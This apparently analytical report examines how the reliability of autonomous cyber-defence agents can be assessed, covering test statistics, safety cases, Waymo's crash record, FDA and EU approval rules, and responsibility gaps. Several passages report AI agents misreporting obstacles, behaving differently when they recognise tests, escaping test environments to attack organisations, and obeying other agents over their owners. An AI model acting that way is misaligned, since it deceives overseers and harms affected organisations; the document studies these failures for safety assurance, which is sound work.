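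Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate was no worse than that of American drivers (1.09 deaths per 100 million miles). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the rate to within 20% would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the equivalent test for injuries would take under 4 million miles without one. Testing can therefore give good evidence about frequent, modest harms. A security centre could likewise measure how often its agent wrongly quarantines laptops long before it could measure how often the agent brings down the whole organisation.

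Strigini still defended this reasoning in a 2025 mailing-list exchange quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025). He thought Kalra and Paddock were right for anyone whose only evidence is accident-free driving, and noted that they assume neither the system nor its use changes. That assumption fits defensive agents poorly.

### When past trials stop being representative

A new version of the model may behave differently from the one the owner tested. Littlewood and Strigini warned that even a small repair can introduce a new fault, that there is no limit to how bad the fault may be, and that only a long failure-free run restores confidence. Language models change much more than that between versions. According to OpenAI's safety documentation, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was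 more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. A security centre that relied on the older model's incident reports would have to repeat its tests on the new model's reports.

Retesting is slow because somebody must decide whether each action was right. Agents that take 600 actions an hour produce 30,000 in 50 hours. An analyst who spends four minutes on each action needs 2,000 hours to check them all, which is about a year's work. The vendor may have replaced the model twice by then.

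The 3/*n* bound applies to cases that arise by chance, but attackers choose theirs. Suppose 1 input in 10,000 fools the agent. An attacker who can try 30,000 random variants on a private copy has a 95% chance of finding one that works, and can then use it on every organisation with the same agent. For those organisations, the failure rate under attack is close to 100%. Attackers who search intelligently will need fewer attempts.

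Models can also recognise tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that more capable models are better at spotting artificial data and obstacles that look designed to provoke them, so a test that seemed realistic to one generation may not seem realistic to the next. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this awareness than its predecessor. If a model behaves differently whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises 27,000 of 30,000, the owner has a bound of 1 in 1,000 from only 3,000 useful trials, and may not know which trials those are.

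In a recent OpenAI study, models that reasoned a lot about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although one might expect models to behave better when they know someone is watching. Models that scored better on the test also tended to do better in real use. Such tests can therefore help an owner choose between two agents, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often either will fail.

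Counting trials is difficult because only those in which the agent could have failed are evidence that it won't. After learning of possible break-ins by its models, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which Claude might have had internet access, and found three incidents. In August it found a fourth in a set of transcripts that the scan had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a further search of about 481 million transcripts, which found nothing else as serious. Dividing incidents by transcripts gives about 1 in 47,000 for the first scan and 1 in 120 million for the last. The second figure overstates safety, because only 9.2 million of those transcripts showed any sign of internet access.

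Tests can be too short as well. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that Anthropic advises other developers to test long conversations, because a model that handles the first message well may go wrong by the fifth. An incident response can run to hundreds of steps, and an intruder can plant something misleading at any step.

### Why tests of single agents do not assure a group

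A centre could improve reliability by having several imperfect agents vote, but the gain depends on how independently they fail. Butler and Finelli analysed this idea for three programs written by separate teams. If each fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together on only about 3 inputs in a trillion. But Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than would be expected if failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are hard, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too.

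Agents built on the same language model probably have more in common than programs written by separate teams. They may also lack the same information, such as the calendar of planned changes.

Shared failures can remain hidden for a long time. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in 10 million hours. Testers could watch for a century and probably never see a joint failure. They might then assume the versions fail independently and overstate the system's reliability several hundredfold.

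Groups of agents can also fail in ways that no single agent can. Two agents guarding a pair of backup servers may each obey the rule "never isolate a server whose partner is down" and pass every test alone. But if both check at the same moment, each finds the partner running and isolates its own server, which takes the service down. Ten agents can form 1,013 groups of two or more, too many to test in every situation.

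In July, OpenAI's agents organised an attack through a shared message board. The company's tests now include whether an agent carries out unauthorised requests from other agents. This addresses a known danger, but interactions between agents will also produce dangers nobody has listed. An owner should test the agents together, as they will run, and treat each new agent as an update to all the others.

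### Starting from what the owner already knows

The 3/*n* bound does not include anything learned before the first trial. Owners usually have such evidence from the agent's design, tests of earlier versions or other organisations' experience. Bayesian inference combines it with new trials, but an optimistic starting belief can determine the result before the trials begin. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, someone wants to claim an even chance of a million failure-free hours after testing for only a thousand. To do so, that person must more or less believe before testing that the system will run for a million hours without failing.

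Conservative Bayesian inference reduces this danger. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) start from the fact that an assessor can seldom be certain of a reliability claim and must state a level of confidence in it. The assessor specifies one modest belief, and the calculation assumes the worst probability distribution consistent with that belief.

Suppose a centre needs a mistake rate of at most 1 in 10,000, and its assessor is 90% confident that the true rate is no higher than 1 in 100,000. The worst case puts that 90% at exactly 1 in 100,000 and the other 10% just above 1 in 10,000, where a bad agent is hardest to tell from a good one. After *n* clean trials, the probability that the agent meets the requirement is at least

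0.9(1 − 10⁻⁵)^*n* / [0.9(1 − 10⁻⁵)^*n* + 0.1(1 − 10⁻⁴)^*n*].

This reaches 95% after about 8,300 trials, a little over a quarter of the 30,000. But an assessor who starts with 50% confidence needs about 32,700 trials, so weak prior evidence does not reduce the testing required.

The method suits model updates quite well, because the owner can justify some initial confidence in a new version that closely resembles a well-tested one. It helps less with the worst outcomes, where the remaining doubt accounts for most of the estimated risk. An assessor who is 99% sure that an agent fails at most once in 10,000 cases must allow that it might always fail if the claim is false. The chance of failure in the next case could then be as high as 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001, or about 1%. More seriously, no record of past attacks justifies 90% confidence about an attacker who is looking for whatever the record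 missed.

A safety case makes use of evidence that no single formula can combine. It is a structured argument that divides a claim about safety into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) recommended making such claims explicit, because no system is dependable in every respect and under all conditions. For an agent that may isolate office laptops, the owner might claim that

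- the monitor blocks every attempt to isolate anything else;
- the agent wrongly isolates fewer than 1 laptop in 100;
- a technician can reconnect a laptop within ten minutes;
- no other agent can use the same controls.

The claim about the monitor might rest on a formal proof, the claim about mistakes on trials, and the claim about reconnection on drills. Dividing the argument this way also shows the owner which parts an update affects. A new model casts doubt on the mistake rate but doesn't weaken the drills or the proof, so *f* stays high for most of the evidence.

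The largest public example so far is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. Its argument that misaligned models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe rests on eight claims, including that the models probably lack strong hidden capabilities, that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably contain some of it if it existed. The weaknesses Anthropic lists include that models may recognise tests more often than it believes and that their abilities might change suddenly as they grow.

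Claims that back each other up reduce risk only to the extent that they can fail independently. If there is a 10% chance that a model is secretly misaligned and an independent 20% chance that the safeguards would miss it, the combined risk is 2%. But a model that can deceive the alignment tests may well be able to deceive the monitors too, and then the risk is nearer 10%. Knight and Leveson found the same kind of problem. A safety case can also omit a danger, so Anthropic had to include a separate claim that it had considered enough of the ways things could go wrong.

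### Widening autonomy in stages and limiting the damage

An owner can gather some of the evidence of safety after the agent starts work. The agent could quarantine test machines first, then office laptops, then unimportant servers, moving on only when its record at each stage is good enough. Failures then tend to appear while they do little damage, and the record comes from the real network instead of a simulation.

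Littlewood and Strigini considered step-by-step development good practice but doubted that it could establish very high reliability. Step-by-step development works when each change is small and engineers understand how the parts affect each other. An agent's owner can make small changes to its authority but not to its model, which the vendor replaces all at once. Owners should therefore move an agent back a stage after a major update, even if it has months of clean records.

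Each new stage also begins with little direct evidence. If a method has worked *n* times out of *n* and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it works next time at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). By this formula, an owner who has widened an agent's authority four times without trouble has a 5 in 6 chance that the fifth goes well. That estimate is too pessimistic if the fifth step is from one model of laptop to another, but it may be too optimistic if the step is from servers to administrator credentials.

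Another solution is to reduce how reliable the agent has to be. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidelines for the British nuclear industry that did not allow anyone to assume safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Designers who needed a safer plant had to add separate protection. The same reasoning applies to an agent whose mistakes cost £50,000 each. If its owner can accept an average loss of £5 per incident, the acceptable failure rate is 1 in 10,000 incidents. If a rehearsed rollback cuts the cost of each mistake to £5,000, the acceptable rate rises to 1 in 1,000, and the number of failure-free trials needed to demonstrate that rate falls from 30,000 to 3,000.

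A monitor outside the agent can reduce the amount of testing needed even further. Suppose 1 in 100 of the agent's decisions is harmful and the monitor misses 1 in 100 of those. Harm then occurs once in 10,000 decisions, and the owner can support each of the two claims with 300 clean trials. Multiplying the two rates again assumes that the agent and the monitor fail independently. They may not, as in the approved migration, where the agent and the people who wrote its limits overlooked the same thing.

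These measures work by preventing agents from causing the worst outcomes. They are of little use for an action like mass revocation, which is valuable because it affects everyone at once and takes days to undo.

### Waymo's record on the road

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, is the best example of safety evidence that accumulates in use. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles in five American cities with nobody at the wheel and were adding about 50 million a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Their rate of crashes causing serious injury or death was 95% lower.

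The injury figure is very unlikely to be due to chance. It implies about 182 crashes, and by Kalra and Paddock's method the true rate probably lies between 0.57 and 0.77. The data come from Waymo, but an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo crashed less often than human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the study covered about 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

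Some critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that Waymo compares new cars full of sensors with an average fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers. The comparison may therefore mostly show the value of automatic braking. This objection matters for judging the software, but less for deciding whether the cars make a street safer. The institute's president, David Harkey, raised the more practical concern that current crash data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

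Evidence about deaths is much thinner. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, notes that Waymo has not driven enough miles to assess fatal crashes separately. Its 271 million miles are close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but that figure assumes no deaths. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026) mentions a death in September 2025, when a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell and was hit by another car. If that death counts and there are no others, Waymo needs about 435 million miles. At its present pace it would reach that total within a year, much sooner than the fleet of 100 cars that Kalra and Paddock imagined.

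Loupia also points out that the figures cover only city streets. Waymo had to suspend its freeway service in May 2026 to improve how its cars handled construction sites. After the service resumed, several cars drove into a construction closure, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November. Waymo, which reported no collisions or injuries, then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

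The cars had driven hundreds of millions of miles on city streets, but this evidently provided little assurance about how they would handle closed freeways, and the repair in May had not solved the problem. Still, the regulator could withdraw permission for the one setting where the evidence was poor and let the cars keep running on city streets. An authority envelope would similarly let a security centre withdraw an agent's permission only where the evidence of its safety was poor.

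How far the comparison holds depends on the type of mistake. Roadworks appear regardless of how well Waymo's cars handle them, so last year's miles are a fair guide to next year's. The same is largely true of the harm a defensive agent does by accident. Migrations, clock faults and odd but innocent logins occur whether or not they confuse the agent, and a centre can count how often the agent mishandles them. It could also pool its figures with other centres. If 100 organisations run the same version of an agent and each faces two possible mass revocations a year, one year without errors gives an upper bound of 1.5% on the error rate. A single organisation would need a century to reach the same bound.

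Evidence about catching intruders transfers much less well, because intruders study the defence and change their methods. Success is also harder to measure, since a missed intruder is less obvious than a crash. Testers can play the attacker, but if they fail to beat the agent, they learn only that it withstood attackers with their skill and budget. AISI found no plateau in models' performance as computing power increased, so a clean test result this year may not hold next year.

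### METR's review and the strong reading

In October 2026 METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an outside assessment of the report's main argument. The reviewers agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples omitted from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

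The review was fairly brief and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it, but removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

Other assessments suggest that the safety margin is shrinking. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025), Bowman, Wagner and colleagues judged the risk from misaligned models "very low, but not fully negligible". According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report: Reading It For The Cybers*, Anthropic had raised its rating to "low" by August 2026, and its best task-based tests of whether models can automate AI research were no longer informative because the models did too well on them. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the risk from automated R&D was low, but thought it plausible that the models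 had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

This matters for the strong reading of the claim, which covers every adaptive action that defenders need. An agent that is safe because it can't do much harm supports only the weak reading. To match attackers who use models like GPT-6.2 Astra, defenders may need similarly capable agents, and an argument from limited capability fails for those agents. Safeguards and alignment would then have to provide the assurance, but METR found those parts of Anthropic's case unconvincing.

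A defender of the strong reading can fairly answer that METR was considering catastrophes caused by models at the company that builds them. A security centre's agent would have narrower access, and most of its failures would be honest mistakes. METR also found that the evidence for the safeguards was inadequate, not that the safeguards don't work. And a more capable agent should make some mistakes less often, since it is more likely to find out about a migration before it isolates the server. But a long record of correctly handled migrations would be weak evidence that the same agent could be trusted with every administrator credential while an intruder was trying to deceive it.

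## Approval of systems that change after they are approved

Regulators usually approve a fixed version of a product. The maker submits a design with test results, and may have to apply again if it later changes the design. This process suits a pump better than an AI agent, which can change often after approval. If a security centre approves an agent in January, by June the agent may have a new model, five months of notes on past incidents, an extra tool and rewritten instructions, while its approval still refers to the January version.

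Requiring a new approval for every change would delay the updates that correct an agent's faults, but requiring none would soon make the first approval worthless. American medical regulators and the EU have both tried to avoid these problems by approving some changes in advance.

### Four ways an agent can change

An agent that revises its plan as new logs arrive is still the same system, just as a chess program is the same program after each move. Approval has to account for changes that persist into the next incident. For practical purposes, such a change makes the agent a new system if it undermines the evidence that justified the approval.

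Replacing the language model comes closest to making a new agent, because what the centre learned about the old model's judgement may not apply to the new one. An owner who rents the model from a vendor may not control when it is replaced. Vendors often let customers stay on a fixed version, but only until the vendor retires it.

Memory can change how an agent behaves without anyone releasing a new version. Suppose an agent mistakes bulk renaming during an approved migration for ransomware and isolates server 14, and an analyst corrects it. The agent may store a note that bulk renaming on server 14 is harmless. The note prevents the same mistake next month, but it also makes the agent ignore real ransomware on that server. Nobody could approve every note if the agent writes dozens a day. The centre can instead approve rules on what the agent may store, when notes expire and who can erase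 them. It should also test the agent with the memory it has built up, because an agent with an empty memory may behave differently.

Whether a new tool needs approval should depend mainly on what it lets the agent do. Read access to the calendar of planned changes gives the agent no power over the network, and would probably have prevented the mistaken isolation. A tool that revokes credentials gives the agent more authority, so it should need a new approval even if nothing else has changed. Suppliers also update tools after the owner has installed them. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies in the other Five Eyes countries, therefore recommends a list of approved tools that specifies their versions.

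A small edit to the instructions can change an agent's behavior more than a new model does. For example, changing "ask, then isolate the server" to "isolate the server, then ask" makes the agent act before it asks. Instructions can also lose their effect without being edited, because on long tasks the software may compress earlier text to make room for more, and a constraint can be lost in the process. Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, reports that the NCSC suggests repeating critical instructions for this reason.

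Limits that a monitor enforces from outside the agent still hold after all four kinds of change, as long as no new tool lets the agent bypass the monitor. An owner can therefore keep the approved limits on the agent's authority in place while the agent changes. But those limits were only part of the case for approval. A new model might isolate the wrong laptop five times as often without exceeding them.

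### Change control plans for medical devices

Makers of AI medical devices have the same difficulty. Their software may improve with data from more hospitals, but a significant change would normally need a new application to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under a predetermined change control plan, the maker asks the FDA to authorise certain future changes together with the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes the parts of such a plan:

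- The description of modifications lists each planned change, whether it will happen automatically, and whether every copy of the device will receive it or only some.
- The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the software, test the result and release it, including the criteria it must meet.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

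Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can carry out the listed changes without a new application for each, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. The maker must follow the protocol, and other significant changes still need an application.

Suppose a device warns nurses when a patient in intensive care is deteriorating. On 1,000 test cases, it detects 190 of 200 deteriorations and raises false alarms for 160 of 800 stable patients. The maker's plan allows retraining on data from more hospitals to reduce false alarms. Under the protocol, a new version must detect at least 190 deteriorations and raise at most 160 false alarms on cases that were not in its training data.

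| Proposed version | Deteriorations detected | False alarms | What the maker may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| First retraining | 191 | 120 | Release it |
| Second retraining | 186 | 60 | Not release it |
| Version that predicts deterioration 15 minutes ahead | 195 | 100 | Apply to the FDA again |

The second retraining produces half as many false alarms as the first but misses five more deteriorations. The plan does not allow that trade-off, though some hospitals might welcome it. The predictive version meets both numerical criteria but still needs a new application, because nurses would use it to treat patients who are not yet deteriorating, and the FDA has not assessed the benefits and harms of doing so.

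The criteria in this example are the same for every version. If the protocol required only that each version be at most one percentage point worse than the last, ten updates could lower the detection rate from 95% to 85% without breaking the rule. Plans also become harder to assess as they include more modifications. Ten optional modifications allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions of the device, and a modification that is safe alone may be unsafe when combined with another.

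A plan cannot cover a new intended use, or a change that the maker cannot describe precisely enough to test. For a defensive agent, the owner could plan to add office laptops of a known type or new read-only sources of logs. Extending the agent from laptops to administrator credentials would be a new use. Installing whatever model the vendor releases next is also a poor candidate for a plan, because the owner can specify the tests the model must pass but not how else it will differ. The plan would approve only the tests, and models can sometimes recognise when they are being tested.

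The greatest difficulty for cyber defence is that defenders do not know attackers' plans in advance. A change to a hospital device can often wait for a new approval application, but a security centre that discovers a new kind of attack overnight may want to give its agent a new tool by morning, a change nobody could have described beforehand. The centre can plan an emergency procedure with a named approver and an expiry date, but the test results for the new tool would still be missing.

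The FDA can also refuse a plan. Defensive agents have no equivalent regulator, so a centre that used this method would approve its own changes.

### Substantial modification in the EU

The EU AI Act of 2024 has a similar mechanism for the systems it classes as high-risk. Before such a system goes on the market, its provider, usually the maker, must assess whether it complies with the Act. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. Under Article 3(23), a later change is substantial if the provider did not foresee it in the first assessment and it affects the system's compliance, or if it alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. Recital 128 treats the modified system as a new AI system.

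Under an exception in Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn are not substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Changes to an agent's memory might qualify if the provider had specified what the agent could learn and how its performance could change. Replacing the model is not learning, so the provider would have to show that it had foreseen the change or that the change did not affect compliance. Adding a tool that lets an advisory agent revoke credentials would probably change the agent's purpose.

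The EU procedure is less demanding than the FDA's in that providers carry out the assessment themselves for most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act. Authorities can ask for the documents later, but no outsider has to approve the planned changes before the system goes on sale.

High-risk systems must also record events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help to identify a substantial modification. Providers and organisations that use these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, which may be too short if an intruder stays hidden for longer. The design must let people understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. The Act also mentions automation bias, but being able to stop a system does not ensure that anyone will notice when it should be stopped.

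None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws.

### Whether a defensive agent is high-risk

Even after those dates, the duties may not apply to most cyber-defence agents. Annex III includes AI used as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. But recital 55 states that components intended "solely for cybersecurity purposes" should not qualify as safety components, which would exclude an agent that only protects a power company's network. Recitals are not binding, but courts use them to interpret the rules, so the exclusion probably holds.

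The exclusion is awkward because it is based on an agent's purpose, even though the harm an agent can do depends on what it can reach. The same recital explains that a failed safety component may endanger people and property. An agent used only for security could do the same by wrongly disconnecting a water plant's controller. The word "solely" leaves some room for argument. An agent that also restarts failed services or balances the load between servers has a second purpose, so its provider may find it harder to rely on the recital.

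Some defensive agents could also be high-risk because Annex III covers AI that monitors and evaluates people's behaviour at work. This might include an agent that scores employees as possible insider threats. Recital 55 would not change this, because it deals only with safety components. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so the NATO group's agent, which may delete software on a vehicle with no human contact, would need no assessment under it.

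Separate EU rules apply to the language model inside a defensive agent. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, protect them against cyberattack and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. EU law may therefore regulate the company that makes the model but leave the security centre free to decide what its agent is allowed to do with it.

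### The Commission's inquiries into Anthropic and OpenAI

The Commission used its new powers within weeks. By 1 September it had sent more than thirty companies requests for information about safety and copyright, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). It did not name the companies at first, but cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reported in October that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests, after both admitted that their models had attacked other organisations during tests.

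On 6 November the Commission sent the two companies more specific questions, including how many incidents had occurred and which of them were in Europe. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told reporters that companies had filed the incident reports the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that Virkkunen said companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. If so, a duty to report incidents works only when companies can detect them.

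The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or possibly in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

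The companies may have a defence in Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development done before a model or system goes on the market. Some lawyers conclude that the Act does not cover models still under test. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* agreed that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing. But the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as the official said happened with Hugging Face.

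The Act's text offers some support to each side. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and agents that break into a working company are acting in the real world. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and an unplanned escape does not fit that definition well. The Commission may have a stronger case under Article 55, which requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that stem from a model's development as well as its use. Bloomberg's sources also suggest that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

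A company could answer that Article 55 applies only to models it has put on the market, and OpenAI had not released the internal model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. The official's reading also has a practical weakness, because if the duties begin only when a model escapes, they begin too late to make the company assess the risk of escape.

### Guidance written for agents

Until the law is clearer, the owner of a defensive agent has mainly voluntary guidance to follow. The most restrictive comes from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, who want organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this rules out an agent that isolates live servers, even with approval. But the same guidance calls for human approval of high-impact actions, so the agencies evidently expect some organisations to use agents for riskier tasks.

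They also warn against checking an agent's permissions only at startup, because an attacker can exploit an outdated decision. They would have the software check the agent's identity and authority for every request. Owners should be able to return an agent to an earlier working version, and should reduce its autonomy after failures. The agent must not be able to change its own privileges or decide when it needs approval.

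The NCSC added interim advice on 20 August 2026, after the summer's incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that formal guidance will eventually replace it. The NCSC wants owners to write down which activities are in scope and what an agent must never do, and to reassess regularly whether the agent's autonomy is still proportionate to the risk. It also wants them to be able to "pull the plug" immediately, which may mean cutting the agent's network access and its connection to the model as well as stopping the program.

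Turner describes four levels of network restriction, ranging from unrestricted access to no outside connection, where the agent uses a model on local machines. An auditor can easily check which level an organisation has reached. But a defensive agent has to reach the live systems it protects, so its owner may have to accept less isolation than the NCSC would like for such a powerful agent. The NCSC also suggests running experiments in office hours first and extending them to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. A defensive agent would therefore start work during the hours when people can most easily do without it.

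The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), deals most directly with change. It suggests that organisations define what triggers a review and match the review to the risk. Refining a prompt might need only a light review, whereas a new model or a change in autonomy might need a full one. A critical change that affects high-stakes decisions might require an immediate new risk assessment. The triggers include changes outside the agent, such as a new business context. Including these is useful because an unchanged agent can become unsafe, as when clocks drifted after maintenance and an agent locked everyone out.

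The weak point is the light treatment of prompt edits. IMDA introduces these reviews because small changes can have large effects, and reordering a few words in a prompt can remove the need for approval before an agent isolates a server. Classifying an edit by what it lets the agent do would be safer.

Two of IMDA's case studies show how organisations apply such limits. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, first gave coding agents only to its own staff, for low-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. It developed and tested controls for approved connections before starting a second phase, so it treated new tools as a reason for new approval. Dayos, a company that automates business software, lets an agent resolve the simplest 60% of its internal IT requests and propose fixes for another 30%, which an engineer must approve. The agent may not touch the remaining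 10%, which include the changes to security and permissions that a defensive agent would need to make.

None of the three documents is legally binding, and they differ in how much an auditor could check.

| Guidance | Status | What an auditor could check | What depends on judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Recommendations from agencies in five countries | Approved tool versions, approvals, separate identities, a working rollback | Which tasks are low-risk |
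| NCSC, August 2026 | Interim advice | Level of isolation, written scope, protected logs, a drill of the emergency stop | How much autonomy the task needs |
| IMDA | Voluntary framework, updated as practice develops | Whether each model or tool change received the review that the organisation's rules require | Whether those rules are strict enough |

An owner can make such checks easier by recording a fingerprint of the approved agent. The fingerprint would combine the model's version number with hashes of the instructions, the tool list, the rules for memory and the authority envelope. Software could recompute it before each task and, if anything differed, return the agent to an advisory role until a person had classified the change. The auditor would then have a dated list of every version that ran to compare with the approvals. The Australian Signals Directorate similarly recommends cryptographic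 proof that an agent is running the expected code. The method is weakest for the model, the most important component, because an owner who rents a model cannot compute its hash and has to trust the vendor not to change it under the same version number.

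## Responsibility when humans and agents act together

An auditor can use a dated list of approved versions to identify which agent locked a company's staff out of their accounts. The people harmed will also want to know who is responsible. The seventh premise of the argument for governable agents is that some person or organisation had both the duty and the power to prevent the harm. This is hardest to establish when several people and agents produced the outcome by reacting to one another.

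### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that neither the maker nor the operator of a machine that learns while it works can fairly be blamed for what it does. People normally answer for a machine because they can predict and control it, but a learning machine changes its own rules. For example, the maker of a lift that learns to shorten waiting times may be able to prove that it will eventually work well, but cannot predict what it will do in a given situation. Society must then either give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept harms that nobody answers for under traditional ideas of responsibility.

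Königs replied in 2022 that such gaps may exist but need not worry us much, because they arise only when nobody was careless or malicious. If a maker, programmer or operator was careless, we can blame them in the ordinary way, even if the machine was unpredictable. The mass lockout that followed the clock drift supports this view, because several people could have prevented it with ordinary precautions, even without foreseeing the exact failure.

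Champagne (2025), in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, objects that a harmless responsibility gap is a contradiction, because blame deters people from causing harm and we lose something whenever we cannot assign it. Champagne also argues that engineers cannot foresee and limit what a truly autonomous machine does. But this argument relies on a "strict free-will-like version" of autonomy, and Champagne accepts that a robot isn't autonomous in that sense if its maker had some input into the particular deed. The owner of a defensive agent chooses its model, tools and authority envelope. According to an article on AIhub, blaming a failure on a system's "autonomous nature" draws attention away from such decisions.

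Even without AI, a group of people can act in a way that leaves no one responsible for the outcome. Suppose a company revokes all credentials only if two managers agree, which is close to what Kang and colleagues recommend. An intruder gets in, both managers refuse, and the intruder empties the customer database. Each manager can truthfully say that approving would have changed nothing, because the other refused. *Voids or Fragmentation*, by Braham and van Hees, shows that in a large class of situations, a group without a dictator can rule out such gaps in responsibility only if different members may be responsible for different features of the outcome. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) proves that when everyone has perfect information, the only procedure with no gap is an "elected dictatorship". Roughly, the group may choose who decides, and that member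 then decides alone. A security centre could do this by naming one incident commander, though it would lose the protection of a second opinion.

Having a commander does not solve the problem either if the commander has too much to review. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) describes what happens when agents produce decisions faster than people can verify them. Someone still signs off each decision, but nobody both authorises and understands it. Better models and tests can delay this but not prevent it. The organisation then has to reduce the number of decisions, make someone responsible for a whole class of them, or let the system act and accept liability for the results.

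### The Accountability Horizon

In *The Accountability Horizon* (April 2026), Tibebu and Shemtaga offer a proof that, beyond a certain level of autonomy, no allocation of responsibility can be legitimate, however good the records and oversight are.

In one framework, each agent has two scores between 0 and 1. Executive autonomy is the share of its behaviour that comes from its own policy instead of one aligned with what people want. Epistemic autonomy is the share of the uncertainty about its beliefs that outside observers cannot remove. Compound autonomy is the product of the two scores.

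The theorem applies only where people and agents form a feedback cycle. In a security centre, one agent might rank alerts, a second respond to them, and an analyst adjust the ranking after seeing the responses. If the analyst reviewed the agents' output but sent nothing back to the agents, there would be no cycle. Let *n* be the number of members in the smallest such cycle, and let Λ be the lowest compound autonomy of any agent in a cycle with people.

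An allocation gives each member *i* a share ρ<sub>*i*</sub> of the responsibility for a type of outcome. It is legitimate if it satisfies four axioms:

- Attributability: a member has a share only if that member's action affected the probability of the outcome.
- Foreseeability bound: ρ<sub>*i*</sub> ≤ κ<sub>*i*</sub>, where κ<sub>*i*</sub> is the probability of the outcome given the member's action and what the member knew.
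- Non-vacuity: at least one member's share reaches some fixed minimum above zero.
- Completeness: the shares add up to 1.

The proof has four steps.

1. Take an outcome that only the members of the smallest cycle can affect. By attributability, nobody else has a share.
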